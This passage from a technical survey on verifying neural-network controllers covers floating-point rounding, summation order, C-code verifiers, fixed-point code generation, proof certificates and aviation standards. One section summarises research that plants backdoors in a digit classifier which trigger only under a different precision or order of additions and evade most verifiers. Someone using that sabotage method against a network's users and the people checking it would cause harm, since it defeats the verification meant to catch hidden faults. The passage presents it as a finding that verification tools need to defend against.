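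An ONNX file also doesn't specify how the device should do the arithmetic. The software that runs it may merge neighbouring layers or choose between several algorithms for a convolution. A graphics processor adds many terms in parallel, and the order of addition can vary from run to run. Mathematical libraries differ in how they round exponentials and similar functions. These differences can change the result only because the arithmetic is inexact.

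Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy when the same training run was repeated on different platforms, and a 6% difference for a complete image-recognition pipeline. Neither figure measures the error in a verified controller, because the first difference arises during training, before verification, and the second includes camera noise.

### Why the order of additions matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but the next one it can represent is 16,777,218. Let a = 1, b = 16,777,216 and c = −16,777,216. Then

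(a + b) + c = 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 = 0,

a + (b + c) = 1 + 0 = 1.

In the first line, a + b should be 16,777,217, but the processor rounds it to 16,777,216. With 64-bit numbers, both lines give 1, but the same problem starts at 2⁵³.

An error of 1 in the crosswind car's command would use up most of its tolerance of 1.25. A small controller is unlikely to contain such large numbers unless someone put them there, and ordinary rounding errors are far smaller. But even a tiny error can break a property that has no tolerance for error. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(|x| + 1). Its exact value rises with x when x is positive. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994, because the processor rounds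 the denominator up. A requirement that a car brake at least as hard when the obstacle is closer could fail in the same way.

Jia and Rinard's search algorithm produced some of the floating-point counterexamples mentioned in the first section. Such cases may be rare in ordinary networks. When Manino and colleagues converted competition benchmarks to C code and reran the known counterexamples, 206 of the 208 properties with a counterexample still had one. This shows that violations usually survive rounding, which is only indirect evidence that proven safety properties do too.

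### Backdoors that depend on the device

Many verifiers compute in floating point and round every bound outwards so that the bounds are certain to enclose the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that such bounds may not enclose the result computed on the device.

For example, in the sum above, a verifier that adds b and c first needs no rounding and gets exactly 1, but a device that adds a and b first gets 0. If the verifier had used the device's order, it would have bounded a + b between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 and the total between 0 and 2, a range that includes both answers.

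Szász and colleagues used such sums to build backdoors into a classifier of handwritten digits. They added a neuron whose weights produce one total under normal conditions and another when the precision or the order of additions changes. The second total causes the network's accuracy to drop from 98.11% to 0.11%. They ran the order-dependent networks in eight environments, combining two software libraries, a CPU or a graphics processor, and batches of one or ten images. They then gave the backdoored networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, with 100 images each.

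| What triggers the backdoor | Environments in which it was active | Verifier configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| A precision other than the verifier's | All those with that precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy version | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

Small changes in how the network was run were enough to trigger a backdoor. With one library on a CPU, the easy version was inactive when the network processed one image at a time and active when it processed ten.

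These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often an honestly trained controller misbehaves. The result should worry a manufacturer that buys a network from a supplier and relies on a verifier to find hidden faults. The hardest version never became active in the test, but Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should still detect it because nobody can easily list every order that a complicated device might use.

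Szász and colleagues propose no complete remedy, but they point out that the bounds are reliable if the device always adds in the same order and the verifier copies the device's order, precision and rounding. A single-threaded program on a small processor could keep a fixed order. If the order is unknown, the verifier has to find the worst order, which they suspect is NP-hard. Simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always find it. Declaring `float32` in a VNN-LIB 2.0 query specifies the precision, but the ONNX file does not specify the order.

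*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network can behave very differently in floating-point arithmetic than over the real numbers. Over the real numbers, a network without activation functions can only compute a linear function plus a constant. In floating-point arithmetic, for any function on inputs between −1 and 1, some such network reproduces the function exactly, up to the rounding of its output, with rounding as the only source of nonlinearity. The theorem is also encouraging for verification, because plain interval analysis finds the exact output range of the networks it constructs. It assumes a fixed order of additions and does not show how to train such networks.

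### Verifying the C code

Engineers can avoid guessing about the arithmetic by verifying the program itself. A tool such as onnx2c turns the ONNX file into C, where the order of operations is explicit. For the crosswind car, the check could look like this, with simplified names for the verifier's built-in functions:

```
float s[2], c[1];
s[0] = any_float();
s[1] = any_float();
assume(-3.25f <= s[0] && s[0] <= 3.25f);
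assume(-3.25f <= s[1] && s[1] <= 3.25f);
controller(s, c);
assert(fabsf(c[0] + 2.0f * s[0] - s[1]) < 1.25f);
```

If `controller` contains the code that scales the readings, the check covers the real conversion from metres as well as the network.

Software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC translate the program into a logical formula that includes the rounding of every operation, and a solver looks for values that violate the assertion. *ESBMC* (2026) reports that a solver with built-in rules for floating-point numbers does better on embedded numerical code than one that reduces every number to individual bits. Even with built-in rules, including the rounding makes the problem much harder than a query over real numbers.

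Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers, about half of them safe. The programs ranged from a single activation function to networks with 170,000 parameters, and each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. The table shows the four tools with the most correct answers.

| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
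| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |

All of CBMC's and Pinaka's mistakes were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but do not lead to a bad controller being approved. PeSCo's ten mistakes were more serious because it declared faulty programs safe. Many false alarms were on programs that call the mathematical library, whose code the tools did not have. When Manino and colleagues supplied an implementation of the library, nearly all the false alarms on those programs disappeared, but the tools solved hardly any more of the programs correctly.

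The programs most relevant to control were 296 checks on networks trained by reinforcement learning to balance a pole, fly in formation or dock a spacecraft. These networks have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. CBMC solved 80 of the checks, and the other seven tools solved none.

Progress has also been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 of the 912 programs but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no mistakes. The study, written by five people who work on ESBMC, reports that an earlier version returned 295 wrong answers because of a bug that the developers found only when they had a benchmark for neural-network code.

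These tools are therefore more useful for checking parts of a controller than for checking all of it. ESBMC solved 72 of 86 checks on single layers with at most ten inputs, and the scaling code around a network is often simpler than such a layer.

### Leaving room for error in the system proof

If nobody can verify the code directly, the proof can allow for a difference between the code and the model. Let c be the crosswind controller that the verifier analysed and ĉ the one on the device. Suppose that their commands never differ by more than η for any readings that the network property covers. Then

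|ĉ(s', s) + 2s' − s| ≤ |c(s', s) + 2s' − s| + η.

The system proof requires the left-hand side to be below 1.25, so the verifier must prove the property of c with a tolerance of 1.25 − η. If η is 0.01, Marabou has to check it with a tolerance of 1.24, and the induction in the theorem prover does not change.

Rounding the sensor readings needs separate treatment because it changes the controller's input. Suppose the device stores each reading as one of 256 levels between −4 m and 4 m. The levels are about 3.1 cm apart, so rounding adds up to 1.6 cm to the sensor error of 0.25 m. The tolerance, given by 3 − w − 3r in the section on splitting a system proof, falls from 1.25 to about 1.203. Subtracting an η of 0.01 for the arithmetic leaves a bound of about 1.193, which the verifier has to prove for readings up to about 3.27 m.

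When a controller picks the action with the highest score, a small error can change the action if the top two scores are nearly equal. If each of the braking car's two scores may be off by up to η, the verifier should require the score for "brake" to exceed the other by more than 2η whenever the car has to brake.

Someone still has to prove that η is large enough. Testing gives only the largest difference found so far.

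### Fixed-point controllers with a proved error bound

Many embedded devices use quantised networks, which replace floating-point numbers with small integers, usually of 8 bits. In the fixed-point version, each number is an integer with an agreed position for the binary point. Integer addition gives the same total in any order as long as nothing overflows, so fixed-point arithmetic removes the ordering problem, but its rounding error is larger. Truncating a number to ten binary digits after the point can lose almost a thousandth each time.

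Researchers have verified fixed-point networks directly, for example with ESBMC in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* (2020). But the general problem is PSPACE-hard, which probably makes it even harder than verification over the reals. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) avoids direct verification by extending VerSAILLE, which derives the property a network must satisfy from a hybrid-system proof. The extended method verifies the real-valued network with an allowance δ for error, then generates fixed-point code whose error provably stays within δ.

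Before they look at the network, they check whether the control envelope can tolerate any error at all. They describe the check as a game in which the controller picks an action and an opponent then alters it by up to δ. The envelope is robust if the controller always has an action that remains safe after any such change.

Some proved envelopes fail this test. One example is the envelope for a robot that can only stand still or move towards a wall. When the robot touches the wall, its only safe speed is zero, and the slightest error pushes it into the wall. Braking earlier does not help, because small errors over many control periods can still bring the robot to the wall. The envelope becomes robust if the robot can also reverse.

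The network then has to satisfy the controller monitor for every possible error. For the crude car from the section on hybrid-system proofs, the monitor was p + Tv⁺ > 0. The new obligation is

p > 0 and −δ ≤ ε ≤ δ ⇒ p + T(v⁺ + ε) > 0.

A verifier can treat ε as one more input. The network that outputs −p satisfied the original obligation when T was half a second, but it fails this one for every positive δ. Close to the obstacle it commands almost no speed, so an error of δ towards the obstacle violates the obligation. Adding δ to its output fixes the problem, because the car then backs away slightly when it is very close.

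In the last step, a tool called Daisy chooses how many bits to give each variable, calculates a guaranteed bound on the total rounding error and writes the code. Teuber and colleagues first tried this on a simple robot controller given by a formula. With 32 bits for every variable, the controller's error was about 0.000005 and it ran in 68 machine cycles. The safety proof allowed an error of 0.25, so Daisy could reduce the variables to at most 17 bits, and the controller ran in 30 cycles.

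They then applied the method to four networks. Two control a car's acceleration: one can choose any value, and the other chooses among three. The other two are the VerticalCAS networks that had passed verification in 2024.

| Network | Verification without errors | Verification with errors | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h |
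| VerticalCAS, "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h |
| VerticalCAS, "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h |

All four passed, and the extra verification time was small except for one network. However, the 2024 cruise-control envelope was not robust because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues had to revise it and prove it safe again. A team that only verified the network more strictly would have failed without learning that the problem was in the envelope.

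Choosing the number of bits for each variable separately also saved less for the networks than for the robot, only 2% to 6% compared with using one size throughout. The VerticalCAS networks needed 42 bits, more than an ordinary 32-bit number has.

The allowance δ can cover inaccurate motors or brakes as well as rounding, but it must then be divided between them. The guarantee holds for all future time, whereas Teuber and colleagues say that the earlier *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* covers only a limited period. The guarantee also relies on Daisy, on the network verifier and on the compiler that turns the code into a circuit. VeriPhy's compiler is verified, but it compiles the monitor and not the network.

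### Replaying the verifier's proof

Every calculation with η or δ assumes that the verifier's verdict on the real-valued network is correct. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) extended Marabou to produce proof certificates for "holds" verdicts. The certificates are based on the Farkas lemma, a result about linear inequalities.

Take the inequalities

x + y ≤ 4 and 2x + 2y ≥ 10.

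The inequalities 4 − x − y ≥ 0 and 2x + 2y − 10 ≥ 0 have no common solution. Multiplying the first by 2 and adding the second cancels the variables and leaves −2 ≥ 0, which is false. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the certificate that no solution exists. Finding multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a system of such inequalities has no solution.

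For a ReLU network, each linear case needs its own certificate. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with a tiny network. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are between 0 and 1, and it computes

v₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂), v₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = 2v₂ − v₁.

The query asks whether y can be between 4 and 5. Marabou splits on the ReLU that produces v₂:

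- If the ReLU is off, v₂ = 0. Adding −2v₂ ≥ 0, v₁ ≥ 0 and y − 4 ≥ 0 gives v₁ + y − 2v₂ − 4 ≥ 0. Since y = 2v₂ − v₁, the left-hand side is −4, a contradiction.
- If the ReLU is on, v₂ = x₂ − x₁, which is at most 1. Replacing −2v₂ ≥ 0 with 2 − 2v₂ ≥ 0 in the same sum gives −2 ≥ 0, again a contradiction.

The complete proof is a tree. Each branching point records a split, and each leaf records the multipliers for one linear case. The tree can also contain lemmas that tighten the bounds on a variable, each with its own multipliers.

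Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so it can make rounding errors too. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new checker in Imandra, which uses exact arithmetic. The checker walks through the tree, confirms that each split covers both states of a ReLU, checks the lemmas and recomputes the contradiction at every leaf. The team could also prove facts about the checker in the same language. They proved the direction of the Farkas lemma that the checker needs, and that a contradiction in the inequalities rules out a solution to the linear query. They also proved several facts about how the checker handles the tree, but left a proof of the whole program to future work.

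Checking a whole proof can still be slow, because a tree may have very many leaves and exact fractions tend to get longer during a calculation. Desmartin and colleagues compared their checker with the C++ one and found that theirs traded scalability for reliability. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) adds that Imandra's reasoning environment is not optimised for speed. An engineer might therefore use the fast checker during development and the exact one for the final network.

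In the 2022 evaluation, Marabou returned "holds" on 113 queries, but the checker could not confirm 77 leaves of their proof trees. The engineer has to rely on Marabou for the cases those leaves cover, though the verdicts may still be correct.

A certificate also covers only the later part of Marabou's work. Marabou simplifies each query before it starts recording the proof, and the Imandra checker receives equations that Marabou has already extracted from the ONNX file. An error in either step would produce a correct proof about the wrong network. Because the certificate concerns real arithmetic, the crosswind car would still need its tolerance of 1.25 − η.

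### Aviation guidance

Existing standards for aircraft software expect developers to trace requirements to lines of code, which does not work for a network's weights. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats implementation as a separate step after training and asks developers to verify that conversion and optimisation have not harmed the properties they established for the trained model. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has drafted a more detailed industry standard. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft from August to mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The supporting documents will take longer, with June 2027 as EUROCAE's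 target for an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, the method used to train many of the controllers described here.
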